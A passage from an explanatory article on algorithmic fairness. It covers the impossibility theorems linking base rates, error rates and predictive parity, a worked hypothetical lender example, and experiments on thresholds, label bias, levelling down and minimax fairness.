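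*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides' figures could be correct, and that one largely explained the other. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants. Because these base rates differ, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have different error rates for the two groups.

### One equation links the rates

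The proof only requires counting. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number of true positives is N × p × TPR, and the number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Therefore

(1 − PPV)/PPV = [(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR]

and, rearranging,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This holds for any set of yes-or-no decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR, each group's false positive rate is proportional to p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group is a positive. In Broward County those odds were 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPVs and TPRs, the false positive rate for Black defendants would still have been 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The TPR was also higher for Black defendants,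 which pushed the ratio closer to two. Changing the cut-off could not fix this. Chouldechova found that predictive parity held at every cut-off from 4 upwards, but the error rates stayed unequal throughout.

The equation also undermines one of ProPublica's arguments. ProPublica found a lower likelihood ratio (TPR divided by FPR) for Black defendants than for white defendants, and inferred that a high-scoring white defendant was more likely to reoffend than a high-scoring Black defendant. But when PPVs are equal, the group with the higher base rate must have the lower likelihood ratio, so the inference does not follow.

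For the hypothetical lender, the odds of repayment are 1.5 in group A and 0.43 in group B, a ratio of 3.5. The table shows what happens to group B as the lender tries to match different rates to group A's:

| | TPR | FPR | PPV | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 20% | 85.7% | 56% |
| Group B, with equal TPR and FPR | 80% | 20% | 63.2% | 38% |
| Group B, with equal TPR and PPV | 80% | 5.7% | 85.7% | 28% |
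| Group B, with equal approval rates | at most 100% | at least 37.1% | at most 53.6% | 56% |

To equalize positive predictive value (the share of approved applicants who repay) at the same true positive rate (the share of applicants who would repay that get approved), the lender must make 100 fewer false approvals in group B. This widens the gap in approval rates from 18 to 28 percentage points. If the lender equalizes approval rates instead, group B's positive predictive value can't exceed 53.6%, because only 300 people in the group would repay.

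If the lender also tried to match PPVs while keeping both false positive rates at 20%, group B's TPR would have to be 280%, which is impossible. Whatever the shared false positive rate, equal PPVs require group B's TPR to be 3.5 times group A's, so the lender could approve at most 28.6% of group A's good borrowers.

A lender may not have enough information to reach every combination of rates that the equation allows. This lender knows only whether each credit report is favourable or unfavourable, so it cannot raise group B's PPV above 63.2% without learning more about the applicants. It can match the two groups' PPVs by approving more of group A's defaulters, but that raises group A's FPR to 70%.

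### The same conflict in scores

Many products use a score instead of a yes-or-no decision, and a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a given threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* therefore treats scores directly. It considers three conditions:

- calibration within groups
- balance for the positive class: actual positives have the same average score in both groups
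- balance for the negative class: actual negatives have the same average score in both groups

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that all three can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

A short argument shows why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. Call the average score of good borrowers y and the average score of defaulters x. Then p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to

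(1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this can hold in both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Every defaulter then scores 0 and every good borrower scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

The calibrated scores from the lender example follow this rule. Good borrowers average 0.74 in group A and 0.52 in group B, while defaulters average 0.39 in group A and 0.20 in group B. On average, a borrower in group A therefore looks safer than a borrower in group B with the same repayment outcome.

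Advertising raises the same problem. Suppose more men than women want to see adverts for football, and a platform's estimates of interest are calibrated for each sex. Unless the estimates are perfect, women who want the adverts will score lower on average than men who want them, or men who don't want them will score higher than women who don't, or both.

Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy all three conditions, but do not guarantee it. In Hedden's coin example, both rooms had a base rate of 50%, yet the average scores differed. A company could always satisfy the conditions by giving everyone the base rate as their score, but that score would be useless for choosing between applicants.

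### Calibration with one equal error rate

A lender could settle for calibrated scores and equality in just one kind of error. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) studied this compromise in *On Fairness and Calibration*. They measured one kind of error by how far actual positives' scores fall below 1 on average, and the other by how far actual negatives' scores rise above 0 on average.

For calibrated scores, these two errors rise and fall together within a group, because their ratio is always p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate. If the worse-served group's scores cannot improve, the only way to match the groups is to make the other group's scores less informative. Pleiss and colleagues do this by randomly choosing some members of the better-served group and replacing their scores with that group's base rate. They proved that no other calibrated method makes fewer errors.

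Suppose the lender first collects better data on group B, which raises the average score of the group's good borrowers from 0.52 to 0.67. Group A's good borrowers average 0.74, but would average 0.60 if the lender gave everyone in the group its base rate as a score. To lower their average from 0.74 to 0.67, the lender has to ignore the credit reports of a randomly chosen half of group A and give those people the base rate instead. This step is levelling down, because nobody in group B gains from it.

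Without the better data, even this is impossible. Discarding every credit report in group A would lower its good borrowers' average only to 0.60, still above group B's 0.52. Pleiss and colleagues found the same limit with COMPAS. Matching the two races' false positive errors would have required scores for white defendants that were worse than assigning them all their base rate. They concluded that the most useful change would be better data or features for the worse-served group, which would reduce errors without harming anyone else.

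### Allowing small gaps

These proofs all concern exact equality, which few regulators or companies insist on. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that the three conditions can nearly hold only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, examined whether the gaps in TPR, FPR and PPV could all stay within a small tolerance, typically five percentage points. They tested 32 pairings of an outcome with a protected attribute, using five datasets that included Taiwanese loans, Ukrainian exam results and US census survey data. For each pairing, an optimisation program searched for a set of people to select that kept all three gaps within the tolerance. It found such a set for 29 of the 32 pairings.

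The program did better when base rates differed little between groups. In the loan data, 21% of women and 24% of men defaulted, and the program succeeded whatever share of people it had to select. It also did better when base rates were near 50%. It succeeded on commuting times despite a 21-point difference between racial groups, but failed on a German exam with a smaller difference, where the rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones.

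The program chose people using their actual outcomes, which a lender doesn't know when it makes a decision. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable selection exists, but not that anyone could train a model to find it. Bell and colleagues say the next problem is to find such models. They also note that combining attributes, such as race and sex, usually widens the differences in base rates, which makes these models harder to find.

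A five-point tolerance does not help the lender much, because the two groups' base rates differ by 30 points. If it raised group B's TPR to 85% and cut its FPR to 15%, group B's PPV would be 70.8%, still about 15 points below group A's. More accurate predictions could bring all three gaps within five points. For example, with TPRs of 80% for group A and 85% for group B, and FPRs of 10% and 5%, the PPVs would be 92.3% and 87.9%.

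A tolerance in percentage points can also be too loose when the rates are low. False positive rates of 1% and 5% pass a five-point test, although one group's rate is five times the other's. Bell and colleagues found that fair selections become easier to find when a company can select only a few people. But very few selections mean low TPRs and FPRs, so the gaps between groups may be small in points even when they are large in proportion.

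*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites Bell and colleagues to argue that inconsistent metrics need not hold back responsible AI. That is reasonable for a product whose groups have similar base rates, but the lender would still have to choose between metrics.

### Which metrics fit together

*Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions* (Defrance and De Bie, 2025) examines which of seven fairness metrics can be satisfied exactly at the same time when base rates differ between groups. The metrics require groups to have equal selection rates, true positive rates, false positive rates, positive predictive values, overall accuracy, false omission rates (the share of refused applicants who would have repaid) and ratios of false negatives to false positives. Any two of these can be satisfied together, but only five of the 35 possible sets of three can, and no set of four can.

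Even the five sets of three offer less than they seem to:

| Equal across groups | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Selection rate, TPR, FPR | Decisions no better than a lottery |
| TPR, FPR, accuracy | A TPR equal to 1 − FPR |
| TPR, PPV, ratio of false negatives to false positives | Any two guarantee the third |
| FPR, false omission rate, ratio of false negatives to false positives | Any two guarantee the third |
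| PPV, false omission rate, accuracy | Possible only for some pairs of base rates |

A group's selection rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where p is the share of applicants in the group who would repay. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups but p differs, the selection rates match only when TPR equals FPR. The lender then approves good borrowers and defaulters at the same rate, as a lottery would. Other researchers therefore count this combination as impossible, while Defrance and De Bie count it as possible because it satisfies the equations.

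The lender's original decisions satisfy the set in the table's second row, but only because the lender approves 80% of good borrowers and refuses 80% of defaulters, which makes it 80% accurate in both groups. If it cut false approvals in group B to 40, it would satisfy the third row instead, wrongly refusing 1.5 people for every one it wrongly approved in each group.

Even when two metrics are compatible, satisfying both can be undesirable. In the lender example, equalizing both PPVs and FPRs would force the lender to refuse more than 70% of group A's good borrowers.

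### Rules that turn away the safest applicants

A lender that maximises profit subject to even a single fairness metric can make strange decisions. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) showed in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* that the most profitable way to equalise positive predictive values (PPVs) across groups can be to approve a group's riskier members and reject its safest.

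An example with a safer group A shows how. Of its 1,000 applicants, 400 have a 95% chance of repaying, 400 have a 70% chance and 200 have a 50% chance. If the lender approved everyone, the group's PPV would be 76%. The lender cannot raise group B's PPV above 63.2%, so it has to lower group A's to match. Refusing the 400 safest applicants lowers it to 63.3%. Assuming that loans with a 63% chance of repayment still make money, the lender wants to make as many as possible, and refusing the safest applicants lowers the PPV with the fewest refusals. Researchers call this within-group unfairness. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a dissertation that includes the earlier paper, warns that constraints meant to improve fairness can leave some subgroups "significantly worse off."

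Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extended this to many more fairness measures, including ones that account for how much a decision helps or harms the person affected. They studied the Pareto frontier, the set of decision rules that no other rule beats on either profit or fairness without doing worse on the other. They proved that every rule on the frontier applies a threshold to the chance of repayment, and that the threshold can differ between groups. Usually the lender approves people above the threshold, but for some measures it approves people below it. For demographic parity, the best rules always favour applicants who are more likely to repay.

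The frontier is the same whether engineers change the data, the training or the outputs. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained under a fairness constraint ended up with different thresholds for each group. It had no access to the protected attribute, but other features gave it enough information about group membership. Adjusting the training may therefore look legally safer than openly setting separate thresholds, yet lead to much the same decisions.

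The frontier could also help in a disparate-impact case, where a court may ask whether the company had a less discriminatory alternative. An expert could estimate how much inequality was unavoidable at the company's level of profit. Wilms and Heitz point out that the estimate requires only the distribution of repayment chances in each group, which is easier to estimate than each applicant's chance. But the frontier includes rules that use group membership, and the law may forbid some of them.

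### Group fairness against individual fairness

Separate thresholds can give two people with the same file different decisions, which violates individual fairness. Adjusting scores causes the same problem. When the lender's scores ignore group membership, they average 0.50 in group A and 0.40 in group B. To equalise the averages, the lender could add 0.10 to every score in group B. Two applicants with identical favourable reports would then score 0.77 in group A and 0.87 in group B, an inconsistency implied by the general argument of Benítez-Peña and colleagues. Leaving the scores alone treats individuals consistently but keeps the gap between the groups.

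This conflict depends on how the lender measures similarity. If pay discrimination costs members of group B $5,000 a year, a lender could treat an income of $35,000 in group B as equivalent to $40,000 in group A. Setting different income thresholds for the two groups would then treat similar people alike. The dispute would then be over whether that adjustment is right, and a lender has a serious reason to doubt it because borrowers must repay loans out of their actual income.

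The lottery of Pleiss and colleagues creates a different inconsistency. Two people in the same group with identical credit reports can get different scores because the lender ignored one of the reports. No choice of similarity measure removes this inconsistency, although everyone in the group has the same chance of having their report ignored.

### Why a constraint costs accuracy

A lender that wants to make as few mistakes as possible should approve everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%. A fairness constraint that changes any of those decisions makes the lender approve someone below that line or refuse someone above it, and either change raises the expected number of mistakes. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) studied this trade-off in pretrial release decisions and concluded from the Broward data that it can be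 large.

The lender now makes the right decision for 1,600 of its 2,000 applicants, or 80%. To meet demographic parity, it could approve 180 more people in group B, all with unfavourable reports, or refuse 180 people in group A with favourable reports. Only 9.7% of the extra people approved in group B would repay, so the lender would make about 145 more mistakes. Of the people refused in group A, 85.7% would have repaid, so it would make about 129 more mistakes. A lender that cared only about accuracy would therefore choose the refusals. Its accuracy would fall to 73.6%, and group B would get no more loans than before. A regulator that wanted more credit for group B would need to require it directly.

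The same logic applies to quality of service. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) considers a group for whom even the best possible system makes some errors. If everyone else must have the same error rate, the overall rate cannot be lower than that group's minimum. Suppose the lowest achievable word error rate is 5% for one dialect, spoken by a tenth of users, and 2% for everyone else. The best overall rate is 2.3%, but requiring equal rates raises it to at least 5%, and all the extra errors fall on the other nine tenths. This assumes that 5% is the true minimum. If the dialect has a high error rate because the developers had too few recordings of it, better data could narrow the gap without adding errors for other users.

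Than also argues that learning from limited data causes disparities even when the labels are perfect. That is plausible for small groups, but one of the theorems offered for it does not rule out equal error rates. It measures disparity as one group's error rate divided by the other's, and proves that in the worst case this ratio is on average at least 1/4. Equal error rates give a ratio of 1, which satisfies the bound.

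### When the labels are wrong

The argument that fairness reduces accuracy depends on the labels being correct. Suppose 200 applicants in group B have identical files, and the lender's records show that 40% of similar past borrowers repaid. The lender refuses all 200, expecting 120 to default and 80 to repay. But its staff recorded some late payers in group B as defaulters when they would have given similar customers in group A more time. With equal treatment, 120 of the 200 would repay. A fairness constraint that made the lender approve the whole group would therefore prevent 40 mistakes, even though it would appear to add 40 when judged by the records.

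Demographic parity pushes the lender towards approving more of group B, whatever the records show. Equal opportunity is calculated from those records, which list the mislabelled borrowers as defaulters, so the lender could satisfy it while still refusing them. If the gap in repayment is partly real, however, demographic parity can lead the lender to give loans to people who cannot repay them.

Label bias also affects the impossibility results, because the base rate in the equation comes from recorded outcomes. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. If the police were more likely to arrest Black people than white people for the same behaviour, the gap between the recorded reoffending rates of 51% and 39% overstates the real one. The conflict between metrics might then be milder than it appears, but the published error rates and PPVs would also be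 wrong, and nobody could correct them without knowing how many offences went undetected.

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, use causal models to ask which metric suits which kind of flawed data. They show that, under certain assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different group metric in each of three situations:

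- When the data measure the groups differently, it is equivalent to demographic parity.
- When people's chances of being in the dataset depend on their group and their outcome, it is equivalent to equalized odds.
- When those chances depend on their group and their features, it is equivalent to calibration.

They also show that, under plausible conditions, a counterfactually fair model is the most accurate one for a population without the bias, even if it looks less accurate on the biased data. A lender could use this to choose a metric by investigating how its records became flawed. But the lender needs a causal model that others accept, and its records may have several of these flaws at once. For example, a lender that approved past applicants partly on their credit history, and then recorded late payments more harshly for one group, has both a selection problem and a measurement problem,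 which call for different metrics.

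## Experiments that enforce a fairness metric

Engineers can make a lender's model satisfy a fairness metric by changing the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. Researchers have compared these methods by training thousands of models on public datasets, and the simplest method, setting a separate threshold for each group, has done surprisingly well. But several experiments found that the gap between groups closed because the model got worse.

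### How the methods work

Reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed in 2012, changes how much each past record counts in training. In the hypothetical lender's records, 600 of 1,000 people in group A repaid and 300 of 1,000 in group B, so 45% repaid overall. If repayment had nothing to do with group, each group would contain 450 good borrowers and 550 defaulters. The engineers divide these expected numbers by the actual ones to get a weight for each kind of record:

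| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 600 | 0.75 | 450 |
| Group A, defaulted | 400 | 1.375 | 550 |
| Group B, repaid | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| Group B, defaulted | 700 | 0.786 | 550 |

In the weighted data, a person's group alone no longer helps to predict repayment. The trained model may still select the groups at different rates, because features such as income can differ between them.

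Adversarial debiasing trains a lending model alongside a second model, the adversary, which predicts each applicant's group from the lending model's score. In each round, the training algorithm adjusts the adversary to predict group more accurately, and adjusts the lending model to predict repayment better while making the adversary less accurate. After many rounds, the scores reveal little about group membership, which pushes the lending model towards demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true outcome, training pushes the lending model towards equalized odds instead, because the scores then help the adversary only if they differ between groups among applicants who repaid, or among those who defaulted.

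Another method, exponentiated gradient, trains a model, measures the gap between groups, raises the penalty for decisions that widen the gap, and trains again. It produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each decision.

Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 method adjusts the thresholds without changing the model. For each group, the engineers plot the TPR and FPR at every possible threshold as a curve. The lender can reach any point on a group's curve by choosing a threshold, and points below it by deciding some cases at random. To satisfy equalized odds, the lender picks the point with the least costly mistakes from those it can reach in both groups.

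Suppose a new score lets the lender approve 90% of group A's good borrowers and 20% of its defaulters. In group B, it can still approve only 80% of good borrowers at the same false positive rate. To equalize the groups, the lender can ignore the score for a randomly chosen seventh of group A and approve a fifth of those people at random. Group A's true positive rate then falls to 80%, while its false positive rate stays at 20%. Sixty fewer good borrowers in group A get loans, and no additional borrowers in group B get one.

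### Newer methods against simple thresholds

Early comparisons gave engineers little firm guidance. Narla (2026) describes two in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*. Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared several methods and found that the results depended on how they split the data into training and test sets. Chen and colleagues (2023) tested seventeen methods, but only on the five datasets supplied with AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit.

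Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, identified two reasons why newer methods could seem better than thresholds when they were not. A newer method might start from a more accurate model. It might also leave a gap of several points but be compared with thresholds that closed the gap completely and lost more accuracy as a result.

They solved this with a step they called unprocessing, in which they took a model trained under a fairness constraint and chose new thresholds for each group purely to maximise accuracy. This removed the constraint's effect on the decisions and showed how good the underlying scores were. They could then set thresholds on any model's scores to leave any gap between groups they chose, and compare models with equal gaps.

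Most of their data came from a US census survey, with tasks such as predicting income, employment and commuting time. They combined four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods and tried fifty settings of each combination, which produced 11,000 models across 11 test scenarios. In each scenario, they took the model with the most accurate scores, chosen without regard to fairness, and set a separate threshold for each group. Within the margin of error, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap in error rates between groups.

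The newer methods helped by producing better scores, to which engineers could then apply thresholds. In three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying scores came from a model trained with a fairness method. However, exponentiated gradient took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it started from.

The number of groups made a large difference. On the income task, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points in error rates across four racial groups, but only 16 points when Cruz and Hardt included just Black and white people. Allowing a small gap also helped. In one of their examples, a tolerance of five points removed the need to decide any cases at random.

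These results fit Wilms and Heitz's proof that the best trade-offs between profit and fairness always use thresholds. The results are strong evidence about lending and similar products, whose data are tables of facts about each person. Cruz and Hardt did not test images, speech or text, and they took no position on whether anyone should equalize error rates.

### When thresholds help and when they backfire

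Narla tested a widely available tool, the threshold optimizer in Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, on data about criminal justice, income, law school, consumer loans, agricultural loans, health care and school grades. The tool adjusted up to three kinds of model on each dataset to satisfy demographic parity. Narla then measured the difference between the highest and lowest selection rates among the groups.

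The thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5 points. Results were similarly uneven on a clinical task, where *FairSelect* (2026) found that only a minority of runs with a single fairness method improved fairness, and that many had no effect or widened gaps between subgroups.

Four of Narla's five failures among the large gaps came from tiny groups. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American. Changing the decision about one Asian defendant moves that group's selection rate by 14 percentage points, and the Native American rate can only be 0% or 100%. When Narla repeated the calculation using only groups with at least 30 test records, which covered more than 99% of the people, the thresholds narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases.

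The remaining failure involved a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It had memorised its training data, predicting every student's result correctly, so its scores for those students were a poor guide to its scores for new ones. Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training data, as Fairlearn's standard examples do, and the gap between boys and girls in predicted results grew from 24 points to 36. When Narla chose the thresholds on records that the model had not trained on, the gap shrank to less than one point. However, the same change made the improvements smaller for the other kinds of model.

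The evidence from the small gaps is weaker than "3 of 4" suggests. The gaps grew from 0.5 to 1.6 points, from 0.9 to 3.1, and from 1.8 to 1.9, and the groups were types of business and income bands, not races or sexes. The count for large gaps also has a problem, because five of the 14 cases use the same law school records. Counting those records once gives 6 of 11 or 7 of 12 before the checks, depending on which version of the analysis is used. These problems don't undermine Narla's practical advice that a company should measure the gap before trying to close it, and then check the result on groups large enough to measure.

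### The price in accuracy

The theorems show that a constraint usually costs accuracy, but only experiments can show how much. Narla's results varied widely, even on the same data. All figures below are in percentage points. The law school models predict who will pass the bar exam, and the gap is between racial groups:

| Data and model | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
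| Law school, logistic regression | 32.9 | 1.0 | 14.8 |
| Law school, gradient boosting | 34.2 | 1.4 | 15.9 |
| Law school, random forest | 33.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| School grades, gradient boosting | 23.7 | 21.5 | 7.6 |
| School grades, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 | 7.6 |

On the COMPAS and income data, the cost was 3.5 points or less.

The larger accuracy losses probably overstate the effect of the fairness constraint. Before the adjustment, the models used an ordinary threshold suited to overall accuracy. The threshold optimizer instead maximised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positives and on negatives. If nine out of ten students pass, this objective makes the one who fails count as much as the nine who pass, and a model optimised for it will make more mistakes overall. Narla did not test the new objective without the fairness constraint, so nobody can tell how much of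 the loss the constraint caused.

### Equal callback rates that hid age discrimination

These measurements also assume that the test labels are right. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they are wrong.

The data came from an experiment in which economists sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. The résumés showed comparable skills and experience across ages, so the difference measures age discrimination.

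Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a company automating its hiring might. They then tried a common remedy, equalizing the groups' base rates in the training data. They randomly deleted older applicants who had not received a callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model selected the top 16% of applicants, and the researchers compared the false positive rates, the share of applicants without a callback whom the model selected.

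Without the remedy, a random forest's false positive rate was 3.8 points higher for younger applicants. With it, the rate on the original test labels was 3.1 points higher for older applicants, so the remedy seemed to have overcorrected. After the researchers corrected the test labels for age discrimination, the same model favoured younger applicants by 4.2 points. For a neural network, the corrected gap was 9.5 points, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of about 10%.

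The illusion arises partly because the test labels record favouritism as success. In the paper's worked example, 100 younger and 100 older applicants received no callback, and the model selects 30 of the younger and 20 of the older, so the gap in false positive rates is 10 percentage points. Suppose that 20 other younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selected 15 of them. The original labels mark those 15 selections as correct. With corrected labels, the model has wrongly selected 45 of 120 younger applicants, or 37.5%.

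The reverse happens to older applicants. Suppose 20 of those without callbacks deserved one, and the model selected 15 of them. Those 15 selections were correct, but they count as mistakes under the original labels. The model selected only 5 of the 80 older applicants whom employers were right to reject, or about 6%, so the true gap is 31 points.

The remedy also leaves the prejudice in the training data. Deleting some of the rejected older applicants makes the callback rates match but does not change anyone's label. The model still learns from examples of older applicants whom employers rejected because of their age, labeled as people not to hire.

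Sariola and colleagues tried repairing the labels instead. They used a model to estimate how much each applicant's chance of a callback depended on being young. They removed callbacks from the younger applicants who seemed to have benefited most from their age, and gave callbacks to the older applicants who seemed to have lost most, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. Training on the repaired labels cut the random forest's gap to 1.7 points and lowered its AUC by about one point.

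That comparison favours the repair because the same procedure corrected both the training and test labels. The experiment's design justifies making the callback rates equal, but it cannot show exactly which applicants suffered discrimination. A company with ordinary hiring records would not even know how many labels to change, since its older and younger applicants may really differ.

Such differences can make the illusion worse. The researchers resampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that made callbacks more likely. After they equalized the base rates, the neural network appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points, but with corrected labels it favoured younger ones by 27 points.

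### Levelling down

A smaller gap can leave no one better off, even when the labels are perfect. The lender that ignores some of group A's scores satisfies equalized odds, but only by turning away 60 good borrowers. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that such levelling down follows naturally from the way engineers choose models.

Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same proportion of each group, but that proportion can be anything from none to all. Engineers therefore usually choose the most accurate model that meets the constraint. Changing borderline decisions reduces accuracy the least, because many of them were wrong anyway. If group A has the higher approval rate, reversing some of its borderline approvals and some of group B's borderline refusals closes the gap. Closing it only by approving more of group B would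 mean reversing decisions that were less borderline, which would reduce accuracy more.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code from Fairlearn's quick-start guide on census data, after letting its decision trees grow deeper. Whether they enforced equal selection rates, true positive rates or true negative rates, the worse-off group's rate rose and the better-off group's fell. Fairness reports usually give only the difference between the groups, so an engineer who relied on them would not see that the better-off group's rate had fallen.

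Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, tested existing fairness methods on image-recognition models that identify attributes such as glasses in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Adding these methods to a model lowered its accuracy for both men and women. The accuracy gap between them shrank because the better-served group lost more.

The explanation is that large neural networks fit their training data very closely. A large image model makes almost no mistakes on its training images, so its error rates there are already close to zero for both groups. This leaves engineers little to rebalance, unlike with a credit model, which makes many mistakes on its own training records. The gap appears only on new images, where the image model generalises better for one group than for the other. A constraint on the training images cannot correct this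 directly, but it can still close the gap by making the model worse overall, since a model that guesses at random has the same error rates for everyone.

Other researchers have found levelling down in different settings. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) tested several methods on combinations of attributes, such as race and sex together, and found that many harmed either the best-off group alone or both the best-off and worst-off groups. Because there were so many small groups, overall accuracy often did not reveal the harm.

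*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that an audit's fairness figures could hide a decline in performance in 69.9% of cases across all methods. However, the rate was 55.0% for pairs of ordinary models that differed only in their random starting points, so most of the cases could be noise. Nearly all of the excess over 55.0% came from threshold optimization, which lowered performance by a similar amount in every group.

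Levelling down can also happen when a platform decides who sees an advert. In simulations by Baumann, when competition from other advertisers was strong, the most profitable way for the platform to equalize access to high-stakes adverts, such as those for jobs, was to show fewer of them to the better-served group. Requiring the platform to show the same total number of these adverts prevented levelling down. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that it was also a practical risk in a live system.

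In Narla's consumer loan data, the model at first predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the fairness metric was enforced, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the model now predicted that about 40% of borrowers in every income group would default, up from less than 4%, when only 20% actually did. A lender that followed these predictions would refuse far more people at every income level, yet the result would look like a complete success to anyone who checked only the ratio. Some of the increase in predicted defaults may have come from the switch to balanced accuracy.

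### The objection and its limits

Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate their objection with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Engineers can first flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, flagging more patients would produce too many false alarms, and a gap may remain. The engineers can still close it by changing some white patients' labels from high risk to low risk, but this leaves more white patients undiagnosed and helps no Black patients.

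The authors argue that levelling down, besides causing avoidable harm, can express contempt for the group it is supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither group had any public pools, and the US Supreme Court allowed it. The closure did nothing for Black residents' standing, since the city had chosen to lose the pools rather than let everyone share them.

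They accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. If a college spends lavishly on its men's football team and cannot afford to do the same for women, fairness may require it to spend less on the men. Levelling down can also work as a protest. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and supporters of same-sex marriage welcomed this. A developer could similarly hold back a model until it worked for everyone. But lowering one group's accuracy without publicity puts no pressure on anyone to fix the problem.

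A defender of equal rates could reply that lenders and employers often have a limited number of loans or jobs, so one group can gain only if another loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues do not object to losses that are necessary to help someone else. Their argument is strongest for medical tests and speech recognition, where a correct result for one person does not prevent a correct result for another.

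### Raising the worst-off group

Instead of equal rates, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a minimum rate for every group. For example, a hospital could require

TPR in group g ≥ 90%, for every group g

Making a better-served group worse off does not help satisfy this rule. Enforcing a minimum selection rate on the census data raised women's rate to match men's, and men's rate did not fall. Accuracy fell more than it did under ordinary demographic parity. The demonstration used the training data, so it does not show how well the thresholds would work for new people.

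A related approach, minimax fairness, chooses the model whose worst-served group has the lowest error rate. Zietlow and colleagues pursued this by repeatedly checking which group the model served worst and adding synthetic images of that group to the training data. They first compared men with women, using 10,000 training images. They then divided each sex according to whether the photograph showed the attribute the model was looking for, and used 160,000 images:

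| | Two groups: before | Two groups: after | Four groups: before | Four groups: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 89.4% | 89.6% | 87.4% | 85.8% |
| Worst-served group's accuracy | 85.7% | 85.9% | 61.7% | 68.1% |
| Gap in TPR between the sexes (points) | 23.2 | 25.0 | 22.0 | 12.3 |

With two groups, accuracy rose slightly both overall and for the worst-served group, but the gap in TPR grew. An engineer who judged the models by equal opportunity would have rejected the better model. With four groups, the worst-served group gained more than six points and the gap nearly halved, while overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

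Minimax training can also do well on ordinary fairness metrics. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared it with several other training strategies and found that it consistently produced small gaps, including in selection rates and error rates.

These alternatives also have weaknesses. A lender can meet any minimum TPR by approving everybody, which is why Zietlow and colleagues prefer to track the worst-served group's accuracy. A minimum selection rate can hurt the people it is meant to help if most of the extra borrowers default, as they would in the hypothetical lender's group B. Minimax fairness also allows a large loss for one group in exchange for a tiny gain for the worst-off group. Somebody still has to decide what minimum is good enough, although Mittelstadt and colleagues would rather people debate that openly than settle it by using the most convenient calculation.

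### Old datasets and simulated drift

Much of this research uses the same few datasets. One of the most popular, German Credit, contains only 1,000 records from 1973 to 1975, and its coding doesn't allow each person's sex to be recovered accurately. Cruz and Hardt avoided it for these reasons, and avoided COMPAS because of problems with how its data were collected. They used census data, which are newer and much larger, but a prediction of someone's commuting time doesn't decide whether that person gets a loan. Success on such data shows that a method can change a model's outputs as intended, but not how borrowers, employers or competing lenders would respond.

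Benchmark experiments also measure a model once, but a lender's customers change and its engineers retrain the model. Narla tested an alarm for this by simulating a change that moved each model's gap 60% of the way back to its original size. The alarm detected the change in five models that had initially met a target of 10 points. Nine others set it off almost immediately because the thresholds had never brought their gaps below the target. Narla chose the size of the change in advance, so the test shows that the alarm can work but doesn't measure how quickly fairness deteriorates in real products.

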